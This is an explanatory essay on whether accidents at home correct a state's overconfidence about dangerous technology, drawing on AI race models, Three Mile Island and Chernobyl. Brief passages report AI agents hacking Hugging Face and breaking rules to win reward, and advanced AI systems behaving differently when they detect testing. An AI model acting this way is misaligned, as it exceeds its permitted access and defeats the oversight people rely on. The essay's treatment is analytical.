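# Accidents at home and national overconfidence about dangerous technology: nuclear power, laboratories and AI

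## What does it mean for an accident to correct a state's overconfidence?

A state is overconfident about a dangerous technology when its ministers, regulators and technical advisers share more confidence in their institutions' control of it than the evidence warrants. They also tend to believe that accidents happen elsewhere, in countries with worse machines or worse discipline. Governments have thought this way about nuclear reactors and about laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) suspect that the leading AI powers think this way today.

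In a familiar account, a government trusts its own safety arrangements until the technology fails on its own territory. It could dismiss domestic critics and accidents abroad, but not a wrecked plant at home. Its leaders conclude that their own system is at fault and that they cannot manage the danger alone, so they agree to binding commitments with other states, including rivals. The usual example is Chernobyl, the power station in Soviet Ukraine where a reactor exploded in April 1986. Within five months, the Soviet Union and its Cold War adversaries had signed two treaties on nuclear accidents.

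That account includes a claim about belief and a claim about cooperation, and one can be true without the other. A frightened government may rebuild its safety system without telling its neighbours, and a government that is still confident in itself may sign a treaty because the treaty requires little of it.

An accident at home is an unintended harmful event caused by a state's own technology, whether or not the harm stays inside its borders. Chernobyl was an accident at home for the Soviet Union, although the fallout reached Scandinavia. Incidents are a wider class that includes accidents, unauthorised actions by AI systems, and events that did little or no harm. One incident occurred in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) belonging to the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Superintelligence and the Triple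 Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the investigations of this incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid from the cooling water had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick or less. Officials can disagree about what a near miss shows, because the last barrier held but it was the only one left.

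### Where the claim arises in AI

Rendall and colleagues write about the competition between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed it. Arms races have always carried the risk that a rival pulls ahead and the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues add a new danger, that people lose control of the technology altogether, which would harm the winner of the race as well as the loser. If both governments believed that, each would have a selfish reason for restraint. A government that thinks its own engineers can control the technology has much less reason to hold back.

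In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI is dangerous and that the United States is the country to handle it. As Rendall and colleagues report his argument, the United States should race to stay ahead because it could use part of its lead for safety work at the critical moment, and then supervise an international safety regime from a position of strength. They object that the plan depends on China not attacking first and on a US government that regards safety as an important goal. They see little sign of the latter in the current Trump administration.

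There is less evidence that governments hold this belief than that essayists do. President Donald Trump's boast that the United States is "leading China, and all others" is about being ahead, not about being in control. Rendall and colleagues also think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they doubt that China is racing towards it. A leader who has never considered losing control has made a different mistake from one who has considered it and trusts their own country to prevent it. An accident might correct either mistake, but it would have to persuade the first leader that the danger exists and the second that it exists at home.

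The finance scholar David Tan formalizes the home-team belief in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two states racing to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, D the damage from a catastrophe, and p the probability that a deployed system is safe. In the simplest version, the winner takes the whole prize, and a catastrophe hurts both states equally, whichever one caused it.

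- The state that deploys first expects pV − (1 − p)D − I.
- The state that waits expects −(1 − p)D.

Subtract the second line from the first and the catastrophe drops out, leaving pV − I. Waiting gives no protection, so the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to go first. Tan then lets each state believe that its own system is safer than its rival's. Write q for the probability, in that state's eyes, that the rival's system would be safe. The advantage of going first becomes:

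pV − I + D(p − q)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the most dangerous form of overconfidence because it grows with the size of the disaster. In an illustrative case, a state faces a cost of 10 and puts its own chance of safety at 0.9. If it rates its rival equally, it deploys once the prize exceeds about 11. If it rates the rival at 0.8 and a catastrophe would cost 50, it deploys once the prize exceeds about 5.6. With the same ratings and a catastrophe cost of 100, it deploys for any prize.

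On this account, an accident at home corrects a state's overconfidence only if it lowers p, the state's estimate of its own competence, which also shrinks its saviour premium. If the accident instead raises D, the estimate of how bad things could get, and leaves the gap between p and q unchanged, the state races harder. This is one reason Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow anyone down. An accident that lowers p also gives the rival a reason to lower its own estimate of the state's competence, which raises the rival's saviour premium.

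Tan assumes these beliefs without measuring them. His examples are company heads (Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI) who have justified speed by doubting other people's safety or intentions. These examples do not show whether cabinets reason the same way.

A second model gives more reason for hope. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose between racing, with an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing. The outcome depends on C, the cost of losing control, measured against a safe victory worth 1. If both states put C high enough, each does better to pause whatever the other does. If both put it low, they race, and the temptation is strongest when they are level. In between are two unstable situations. In one, both prefer a joint pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In the other, the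 leader pauses and the laggard, seeing a chance to overtake, does not. The paper stresses that states act on the cost they perceive, so an event that raised the perceived cost could change the outcome, provided it did so in both states.

The two models treat D and C differently, though these are nearly the same quantity, because they make different assumptions about what waiting achieves. In Tan's model the race is already under way, and a state that holds back merely leaves deployment to its rival. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a joint pause lowers the danger. So what matters most is whether a state that has lost confidence in itself has any reason to expect its rival to hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma, in which states would prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe that others will. Their remedy is a system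 for verifying compliance, which an accident does not supply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more optimistic and think that cooperation is "far from unrealistic" once the leading nations understand the risks of racing.

Many people who write about AI put some hope in a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger believable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that the head of one leading AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, since it would get governments to regulate. That account is second-hand and anonymous, and it concerns regulation at home rather than a pact with a rival. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, did link accidents to relations between rivals. Before the US-China talks on AI of September 2026, it argued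 that recent incidents with rogue AI made the timing critical, and it urged the two governments to share their worries about losing control.

### The four steps

Between an explosion and a treaty a good deal has to happen. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima, the laboratory leaks and the AI incidents of 2026 can all be tested against the same four steps:

1. The accident becomes known, to the country's leaders first and then to people outside the government.
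2. Leaders trace it to their own system and not to one culprit.
3. They make costly changes at home.
4. They accept obligations to other states.

An accident can fail to correct overconfidence at any of these points. Instruments in other countries pick up fallout, but misbehaving software may go undetected. Rendall and colleagues point out that the most advanced AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, and that experts disagree about whether anyone would spot a dangerous system in time.

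A state can most easily keep its confidence after an accident by finding a culprit. If a careless operator caused a nuclear disaster, the state can punish the operator and keep its other reactors running. Blaming a culprit is even easier with AI, because private industry dominates its development, whereas states ran the early nuclear programmes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found this difference throughout the 43 works it reviewed. A government can therefore treat an AI accident at home as one firm's failure and remain just as confident in the national system.

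Costly changes are those a government would rather have avoided, such as closed plants, expensive refits, delayed programmes or an end to some secrecy. An obligation to other states is a duty whose breach entitles other governments to complain. A communiqué that expresses shared concern does not count. An obligation to allies is weaker evidence than one to rivals, because the claim is that lost confidence can overcome rivalry.

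Each step must also lead to the next. If a government signed an agreement without ever admitting that its own system was at fault, the treaty would not support the claim. Hatz reports a warning from the historians in her review that history has no counterfactuals and that a single precedent is a sample of one. That warning applies here, since nobody can rerun 1986 without the explosion to see whether the treaties would have come anyway. A handful of cases can still show where one step failed to lead to the next.

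### How to tell that confidence has fallen

Nobody can measure a government's confidence directly. Private records, meaning minutes, internal memoranda and diaries, come closest because they were not meant for the public. One example is the notes of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's session on Chernobyl with his Politburo, the ruling party committee. But officials protect themselves in private too, and many archives open decades late or never, so for the AI incidents of 2026 this evidence will probably be missing for years.

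Public statements are plentiful but much weaker evidence, because a minister facing anxious voters has reason to sound calm whatever he thinks. The most informative statements are those that hurt the speaker, as when a government admits that a design is defective while still running a dozen plants of that design.

Costly acts are harder to fake than words, but they don't show why a government acted. A government might close a plant because it had really lost confidence in the technology. It might also do so out of embarrassment, because its neighbours threatened to stop buying its food, or because it wanted to look responsible before an election or a summit.

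The best way to tell whether an accident has made a government doubt its own system, or has only brought embarrassment or foreign pressure, is to look at what officials do where nobody is watching. A government that doubts its system will inspect the sister plants, look for other mistakes, and keep funding the work after the reporters have left, while one that only wants the embarrassment to end will work hardest on the plant in the news. Changes that go no further than a foreign demand suggest pressure.

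A government can be very confident and right, so whether it was overconfident depends on what its own people could have known beforehand from earlier faults, internal warnings and engineers' calculations. A record without accidents is poor evidence of good control, since good luck can produce the same record for a long time. Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success in controlling AGI would breed complacency, just as they think decades without a nuclear war have led states to behave as though deterrence will always work. Confidence can also fall too far, as when a country panics and shuts a sound plant, so a loss of confidence doesn't always make a state's view of itself more accurate.

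### Reactors and the IAEA

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in its core, which holds the fuel. Each split releases neutrons that can split more atoms, and most reactors use a material called a moderator to slow the neutrons, which makes them more likely to cause further splits. Water flows through the core and carries the heat away to make steam for the turbines. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by inserting rods that absorb neutrons, but radioactive fragments in the fuel keep decaying and producing heat. This heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power at the moment of shutdown and still more than 1 per cent an hour later. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts, which is called a meltdown. The containment, a sealed steel and concrete structure around the reactor, is meant to hold in the radioactive material that escapes from the fuel.

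The RBMK, the Soviet reactor type at Chernobyl, worked differently from most Western reactors. In those, water is both coolant and moderator, so the chain reaction weakens if the water boils away. The RBMK used graphite as its moderator and water only for cooling. The water also absorbed some neutrons, and it absorbed fewer when it turned to steam, while the graphite kept moderating the reaction. At low power, losing water could therefore speed up the reaction, which boiled off more water and sped it up further. The RBMK also lacked a Western-style containment around the whole reactor. Foreign governments that said their own reactors could not fail in the same way were mostly right about the physics.

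The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental body in Vienna, founded in 1957, that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and publishes safety standards. Each state remains responsible for the safety of the reactors it runs. Both the United States and the Soviet Union were members in 1986.

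## What did Three Mile Island change in the United States?

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station on an island in the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania, about ten miles from the state capital, Harrisburg. On 28 March 1979 its newer reactor, Unit 2, which had been in commercial service for three months, lost cooling and part of its core melted. The accident led the United States to rebuild much of its system for supervising reactors, but it did not lead to a treaty.

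### The accident

Unit 2 had two water loops. The primary loop carried heat away from the core under high pressure, and the secondary loop absorbed that heat in steam generators and drove the turbine. At about 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the secondary loop stopped, and the turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. The core still gave off decay heat, which a backup water supply should have carried away, but someone had left its valves closed, and the operators took eight minutes to notice.

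Pressure in the primary loop rose, and a relief valve opened on the pressuriser, the tank that regulates that pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water poured out as steam. A light in the control room indicated that the valve was closed, but it only showed that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

The operators also had no gauge for the water level over the core. The vessel was always full in normal operation, so nobody had seen a need for one, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. The operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, which was high. They concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. When the main coolant pumps began to shake, they switched those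 off as well.

About 32 minutes into the accident, thermometers at the top of the core went past their upper limit of 700°F. The crew thought the instruments had failed, according to *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, a timeline by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the industry. More than two hours after the valve stuck, someone closed a second valve behind it. By then the water around much of the core had boiled away.

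The containment held, but pumps had moved contaminated water into a neighbouring building, and some radioactive gas escaped through it. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray and 100 to 125 a year from natural sources. It reports no detectable effects on health.

The authorities' response was confused. When plant staff phoned the NRC's regional office that morning, they reached an answering service. Two days later, officials in Washington mistook a radiation reading taken directly above the plant for one taken beyond its fence, and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. He did not order an evacuation, but about 140,000 people left. Over the weekend, NRC staff feared that hydrogen in the reactor vessel would explode,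 until they found a mistake in their chemistry.

Most of the reforms were under way before anyone knew that the 1979 accident had melted about half the core. Engineers lowered a camera into the reactor vessel in 1982 and saw a cavity where the top of the core had been, and in 1985 they found that molten material had run to the bottom.

### What the industry and its regulator had believed

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which the engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the NRC, supported the industry's confidence by putting the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. With some 70 reactors running, that meant about one meltdown every three centuries. But the study also found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, the accident that regulators had worried about most.

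A near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had already shown how this could happen. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open there, and the operators also misread the pressuriser and cut back the emergency cooling. They were luckier, because the reactor was at about 9 per cent power and they found the open valve in about twenty minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. Nobody passed the warning to the crew at Three Mile Island.

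President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission, reported that October. It concluded that after years without evidence of harm to the public, the belief that nuclear plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction", and that this was why people had failed to take steps that could have prevented the accident. It wanted them to assume instead that nuclear power is dangerous by nature, and to keep asking whether the safeguards were good enough.

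Within seven months of the accident, the president's own commission had described something close to national overconfidence. The NRC's separate inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, agreed. Devanney's *TMI Lessons* quotes its judgement that without basic changes in the industry and its regulation "it could happen again". The GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review by Congress's auditors of eight investigations of the accident, adds that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time and had not considered most of them important. Officials therefore had no excuse for their confidence.

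The operators and their employer, Metropolitan Edison, were both open to blame. The operators had turned off the cooling that would have saved the core, and the company later pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over leak tests done before the accident. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned a malfunction into a serious accident, but it traced those actions to poor training, unclear procedures, a confusing control room and the failure to learn from earlier events.

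The accident made American leaders doubt how people were running and regulating reactors, but they still thought the United States could run them safely. The commission did not find nuclear power too dangerous to continue, and its members could not agree on a pause in new construction permits. Carter accepted most of its advice and said that the country could not shut the door on nuclear power.

### The reforms

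The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* reports that the scholar Joseph Rees grouped the commission's proposals under four headings, none of them about equipment: management involvement, shared standards of conduct, learning from experience, and professionalism. The commission also wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, but Carter kept the five and gave their chairman more power.

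The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980, and that year it adopted an action plan for every plant. Owners had to fit better instruments and improve valves, backup water supplies and control rooms. They also had to report significant events immediately to an NRC operations centre staffed around the clock. The NRC placed at least two resident inspectors at each plant, expanding a programme it had begun before the accident. In the late 1980s it kept several badly run plants shut for years.

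After the accident, each plant also needed a tested emergency plan for the surrounding area, including a zone of about ten miles where people might have to shelter or leave. Local and state officials took part in the drills, which gave them new influence over reactors.

Training grew fastest after the accident. Operators had previously practised on simulators, which were replica control rooms connected to a computer, but nobody had programmed them to reproduce what happened at Three Mile Island. The industry had 12 full-scale simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988, according to figures in *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996). Training staff increased eightfold in the decade after the accident, while the number of operating plants rose by 66 per cent.

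The companies also began to police one another. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, and by the end of 1980 every American utility running or building a reactor had joined. By 1985 INPO had more than 400 employees and a budget of $44 million. Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other companies, spend time at each plant, compare it with the best in the industry and report privately to its managers. INPO has no legal power, but it has influence because the industry's insurer takes an interest in the results and because chief executives do not want their peers to see them ranked at the bottom.

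Self-interest explains much of this. Another accident at the worst-run plant might have closed every plant, so each company had reason to care about the others' standards. A credible industry institute might also spare them heavier federal regulation. Standards were enforced, at least at times. After inspectors learned in 1987 that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty, the NRC shut the plant down, INPO told the owner's directors that its management had failed, and the chief executive left.

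### Did the plants become safer?

The NRC credits the reforms with making reactors much safer, but it is judging its own work. David and colleagues, economists working outside the industry, looked for a change in unplanned outages. More than 70 per cent of these began with a scram, a sudden emergency shutdown. Scrams strain the equipment and rely on safety systems that might fail, so fewer scrams mean fewer chances of a serious accident.

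The study covers all 47 American plants of more than 200 megawatts that were in commercial operation before 1976. It follows 5,349 operating spells, or stretches of running between one stop and the next, from 1976 to 1991. A simple count of stops would mislead, because a plant that is shut for repairs cannot have an outage, and plants tend to stop more often just after restarting. The model therefore estimates a hazard, the risk that a plant that has run for t days will stop unexpectedly at that point:

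h(t) = λ(t) × exp(α + βx)

Here λ(t) is the pattern of risk over a spell, which all the plants share, and x covers circumstances such as the time since refuelling and the length of the last outage. Each plant has its own α in each of three periods, so the change in α measures how much the plant improved after allowing for the other factors in the model.

| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
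| Average operating spell | 26 days | 33 days | 53 days |
| Outages caused by operator error | 9.9% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Risk of unplanned outage (1976–79 = 1) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

The risk was about a fifth lower in the first period after the accident and nearly half lower in the second. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the relative risk in the second period runs from 0.46 to 0.56, so chance is a poor explanation. The raw counts also suggest that training helped. Operator error stopped a plant about once in 260 days of running before the accident and about once in 1,100 days by the last period, while outages from equipment failure became roughly two and a half times rarer.

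The plants with the highest risk before the accident improved most. Of the 15 riskiest, 12 improved significantly, compared with 3 of the 15 least risky. Palisades in Michigan went from 2.13 times the average to 0.89 times. Neither reactor at Peach Bottom improved significantly.

David and colleagues say that their results cannot show definitively whether the reforms caused the improvement. They argue that plants usually improve quickly when young and then level off, whereas these improved fastest in their second decade, when the new training and inspections would have taken full effect. But the reforms reached every plant at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The last period also begins in 1986, the year of Chernobyl, which may have contributed to the improvement. The utilities also had a financial reason to improve. The 27 plants that improved significantly lost 125 fewer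 days a year to unplanned outages, which saved about $48 million a year in replacement power.

The outage rate also has a serious weakness as a measure of safety. Before the accident, Three Mile Island Unit 1, the twin of the reactor that melted, had the lowest risk of all 47 plants by this measure, at a quarter of the average. Anyone judging the site by its outages in 1978 would have had good reason to think it was safe, even though Unit 1 had the same valve flaw as its twin.

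Even so, officials kept carrying out the reforms without public attention, for more than a decade and at dozens of plants that had never been in the news. The improvement did not last everywhere. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant and wanted an early shutdown, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general later found that the cost to the owner had strongly influenced that decision.

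### Did the accident end reactor building?

The familiar account is that the accident frightened Americans out of building reactors. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a student thesis, makes a version of this claim. It argues that the accident "dramatically altered" the country's willingness to develop nuclear power but did not stop the existing industry. If that were right, the halt in reactor building would be by far the most expensive sign of lost confidence.

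Orders for new reactors in the United States collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities ordered about 40 in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978, and they had already cancelled dozens. The oil shock of 1973 had slowed growth in electricity demand, so companies no longer needed the plants they had planned. Construction was running late, and high interest rates made every year of delay more expensive. Utilities would have cancelled many reactors even without the accident.

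The accident worsened the problems of plants already under construction, because owners building with borrowed money had to change designs partway through. It may also have prevented a recovery in the 1980s, though nobody can show that one would have happened. Utilities placed no new orders that led to a finished reactor until the 2000s.

Two nuclear projects failed in these years for different reasons. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the Northwest, abandoned two half-built reactors in 1982 because of high costs and weak demand, and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds the next year. At Shoreham on Long Island, the owner finished a reactor, but the county and then the state refused to take part in evacuation planning, insisting that nobody could clear the island in time, and the plant never entered commercial service. Shoreham is better evidence of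 the accident's influence, because the new planning rules gave local politicians a veto. But while the politicians had lost confidence, federal officials were still trying to open the plant.

The federal government, meanwhile, kept licensing reactors. In the decade after the accident, the NRC allowed more than forty new ones to run at full power, most of them begun in the mid-1970s. President Ronald Reagan, who took office in 1981, wanted faster licensing. The halt in orders is therefore weak evidence of what the government believed. The action plan, the licensing pause and the long shutdowns are better evidence, because officials chose them.

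### Why no treaty followed

Abroad, the accident led mostly to meetings and advice. In January 1980 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, held a workshop on managing reactor accidents, where the opening paper compared Three Mile Island with an oil-well blowout in the North Sea. The NRC began to share more of its safety knowledge with other regulators. In 1982 the IAEA set up Operational Safety Review Teams, which send experts from several countries to a plant for about three weeks. The teams go only if the government invites them, and the government can ignore their recommendations. The first mission went to South Korea in 1983. The IAEA then issued non-binding guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985.

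So step four was missing, although the first three had gone further than in most accidents. The simplest reason is that no harm crossed a border. The radiation was slight even at the plant's fence, so no other government had a complaint or needed to ask Washington why it had not been told. The Soviet Union didn't press for an agreement either, because its officials blamed the accident on capitalism.

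The Kemeny Commission's recommendations dealt with the NRC, the utilities, training, technical assessment, public health, emergency planning and the public's right to information, all of which Americans could put right with their own money and engineers. A foreign inspector would have added little, and most governments disliked the idea of foreigners judging their reactors anyway.

The American response to Three Mile Island is a problem for the idea that lost confidence leads to international cooperation. Officials did lose confidence in their own arrangements, but they responded with repairs at home, which gave them reason to trust those arrangements again. A country whose own system fails needs some further reason to turn to other states, such as a danger it cannot contain alone or neighbours who demand a say. The United States did not host an IAEA review team until 1987, at Calvert Cliffs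 in Maryland, more than a year after Chernobyl.

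## How did Chernobyl change the Soviet leadership's view of its own reactors?

By the time Soviet officials blamed Three Mile Island on capitalism, an accident had damaged one of their own reactors. In 1975 the chain reaction ran away in one part of the core of Leningrad's first RBMK. In 1982 fuel failed in the first reactor at Chernobyl. The IAEA's safety advisers concluded in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) that both accidents had pointed to major weaknesses in the RBMK and that engineers had changed very little afterwards. The operators at Chernobyl didn't know what had caused the Leningrad accident because the organisations that ran the plants exchanged so little information.

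In 1983 engineers starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4 found a fault in the neutron-absorbing control rods. Each rod had graphite hanging below it. When operators raised a rod all the way, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with about 1.25 metres of water beneath it, and when the rod dropped, the graphite pushed that water out. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so an emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The RBMK's designers told the other plants and promised to correct the fault but never did. Many engineers apparently thought that the conditions in which it mattered would never arise.

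The designers had also calculated that a reactor that lost all its cooling water would shut itself down, but calculations in 1980 and 1985 predicted a runaway reaction. The design broke the Soviet Union's own safety rules. Until the mid-1980s, the body that was supposed to enforce those rules was a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which supervised reactor design and made the country's nuclear weapons. Soviet engineers therefore had enough evidence before 1986 to show that the leadership's confidence was misplaced.

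One public warning came in 1979 from Nikolai Dollezhal, whose institute had designed the RBMK. In the party journal *Kommunist*, he objected to building nuclear stations in crowded parts of the country, though he did not criticize the reactors' design. The nuclear ministries rejected the warning, and officials humiliated him at a press conference in front of foreign journalists. A few years later the chemist Valery Legasov signed an article in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, that presented nuclear power as a benchmark of safety.

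Officials at the Energy Ministry, which ran the station, considered Chernobyl exemplary. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Another Chernobyl 'Not Possible,' Soviets Assert*, it had the best reliability record of the 15 Soviet units of its type. Three Mile Island's Unit 1 had a similarly misleading record before 1979.

### The explosion and the first days

On the night of 25 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were preparing to test whether a turbine that was still spinning after losing its steam could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. A delay had kept the reactor at half power for about eleven hours, and xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core. When the operators reduced the power further, it fell to 30 megawatts of heat, although the planned level for the test was 700 to 1,000. They raised it to 200 by pulling out nearly all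 the control rods, and decided to go ahead.

The test began at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April. The pumps slowed, more of the water turned to steam and the reaction sped up. After 36 seconds the shift foreman ordered an emergency shutdown. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in, and they entered graphite first. The reactor exploded within seconds. The IAEA's advisers think the rods were probably decisive, but that nobody may ever know for certain.

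Soviet leaders did not know at first how bad the accident was. In the Energy Ministry's first report to them, included in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), officials claimed that the fire was out, that water was cooling the core and that nobody needed to leave the nearby town of Pripyat. The government evacuated the town the next day.

The Politburo discussed the accident on 28 April, the day the radiation alarmed Swedish monitoring staff. The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986) shows Gorbachev pressing for a quick public statement and his colleagues agreeing. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, argued that the Americans would notice the radioactive cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wanted wording that would not cause panic, and the head of the KGB pointed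 out that only a small circle of people knew about the accident. The Politburo also heard that the staff had been following the regulations, the opposite of what the government said in July.

The announcement that evening was a few sentences long, and Gorbachev did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May. On 8 May the Health Ministry secretly raised the permitted radiation dose for the public tenfold. Governments often allow higher doses in an emergency, but not usually in secret. The journalist Alla Yaroshinskaya, who copied the secret records in 1991, argues that the new limits explain why hospitals suddenly discharged many of their ten thousand patients.

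### The Politburo session of 3 July

The Politburo met on 3 July 1986 to hear the results of the government's investigation, and two incomplete records of the meeting survive. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (Chernyaev, 1986) contains the notes of Anatoly Chernyaev, an aide loyal to Gorbachev. *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (National Security Archive, 1986) is a translation of an official working copy, which has been published only in excerpts. The two records agree on the main arguments but differ on some details. In Chernyaev's notes, for example, Gorbachev counts 104 "accidents" at Chernobyl in five years, but the working copy shows that these were emergency shutdowns, about a third of them caused by staff.

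Boris Shcherbina, the deputy prime minister who had led the investigation, began by calling the operators' mistakes the main cause. He said that "mistaken confidence in the absolute safety" of the station had become a dangerous conviction. The Kemeny Commission had described the American industry in almost the same terms seven years earlier.

He then described the design's faults. Losing water sped up the reaction twice as much as the designers had predicted, and the control rods could make this worse as they entered the core. The reactor had no automatic shutdown for dangerously low power, and its operators received the rod positions only every five to seven minutes, though they sometimes had to act within seconds. His experts expected other countries to shun the RBMK after an international inspection. He wanted to stop building new stations with this reactor but finish six units already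 under construction.

According to Chernyaev's notes, Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary responsible for energy, said that "we created a legend about the absolute safety" of nuclear power stations and that an entire philosophy grew up around it. He thought this had made the accident inevitable. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, said that if the accident had not happened at Chernobyl, it would have happened somewhere else.

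Gorbachev attacked the ministries and scientific institutes, complaining that for years specialists had assured the Politburo that everything was under control and had expected it to look up to them as gods. When Alexander Meshkov, the first deputy minister of Medium Machine Building, insisted that the RBMK was safe if operators followed the rules, Gorbachev asked why he had signed a proposal to stop building it. Meshkov's minister, Yefim Slavsky, denied that they had signed anything. He called the RBMK a good, durable reactor and said the first one had run for 30 years without trouble. He blamed the accident on a pointless experiment conducted by people who had no right to do it.

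The two men could defend the reactor because the operators had made serious mistakes. But their defence implied that every RBMK was safe only if nobody made such mistakes again. Gennady Shasharin, a deputy energy minister, weakened their defence further when he was asked whether he had known that the reactor was unreliable. He said yes, but that nobody would find it in the papers.

After Chernobyl, the Soviet leaders stopped trusting their nuclear experts but still trusted the party to supervise them. Gorbachev and Ligachev both thought the ministries had failed because they had escaped the party's control, and Gorbachev said the party's Central Committee could have prevented the accident if it had received correct and timely information. Savranskaya (2020) notes in *Top Secret Chernobyl* that Gorbachev criticised the siting of the stations as if the Politburo itself had not approved it.

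Yegor Ligachev, the second most powerful man in the party, criticised the self-assurance of the ministries, but he also said that the country had shown the world it was "capable of dealing with this on our own".

Gorbachev noticed that the draft resolution contained nothing about the international side of the accident, and he told his colleagues to inform the socialist countries, the IAEA and the world honestly. At least part of his reason was that the West already knew the facts, so secrecy would only do harm. He also spoke of the political damage and of people abroad using the accident to discredit Soviet science. These remarks are signs of embarrassment and outside pressure as much as of doubt. In the same speech, he asked his colleagues not to rush to publish anything about the session.

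### What the government told the world

The Politburo published its verdict on 19 July. It blamed the accident on a series of gross breaches of the rules by workers at the station, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Blame Atom Disaster on Negligence*. The government dismissed four officials, among them Shasharin, Meshkov and a deputy director of the institute that had designed the reactor, and created a new ministry for nuclear power. But the published explanation left out the design faults that Shcherbina had listed sixteen days earlier.

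In late August Soviet scientists described the accident to foreign experts at an IAEA meeting in Vienna. Their paper, the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986), gave the prime cause as "an extremely improbable combination" of violations by the staff. It acknowledged that losing water could speed up the reaction, and Western delegates praised its candour, but it did not explain the fault in the control rods. The only sign of that fault was in a list of repairs, which proposed keeping the rods partly inserted so that the reaction could not increase in the lower core as they came down.

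Legasov, who led the delegation, told the closing session that a similar accident was "not possible anywhere in the world", though he also urged experts to check their systems two or three times. According to the Soviet paper, the repairs would guarantee safe operation. Seven weeks earlier, the Politburo had heard that a Soviet specialist expected the RBMK to fall short of international standards even after reconstruction.

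The meeting led to the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1 after the advisory group. It relied on the Soviet account and gave prominence to the operators' violations. The 1992 revision, INSAG-7, drew on two later Soviet inquiries and withdrew several of the charges:

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
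|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed before the accident |
| They switched off the emergency core cooling | The chief engineer could authorise this, and had done so; it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked a shutdown signal from the turbines that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
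| They ran all eight main pumps at once | No document forbade it, though the flow through some pumps broke the rules |
| They left too few control rods in the core | True, but they did not know how dangerous this made an emergency shutdown |

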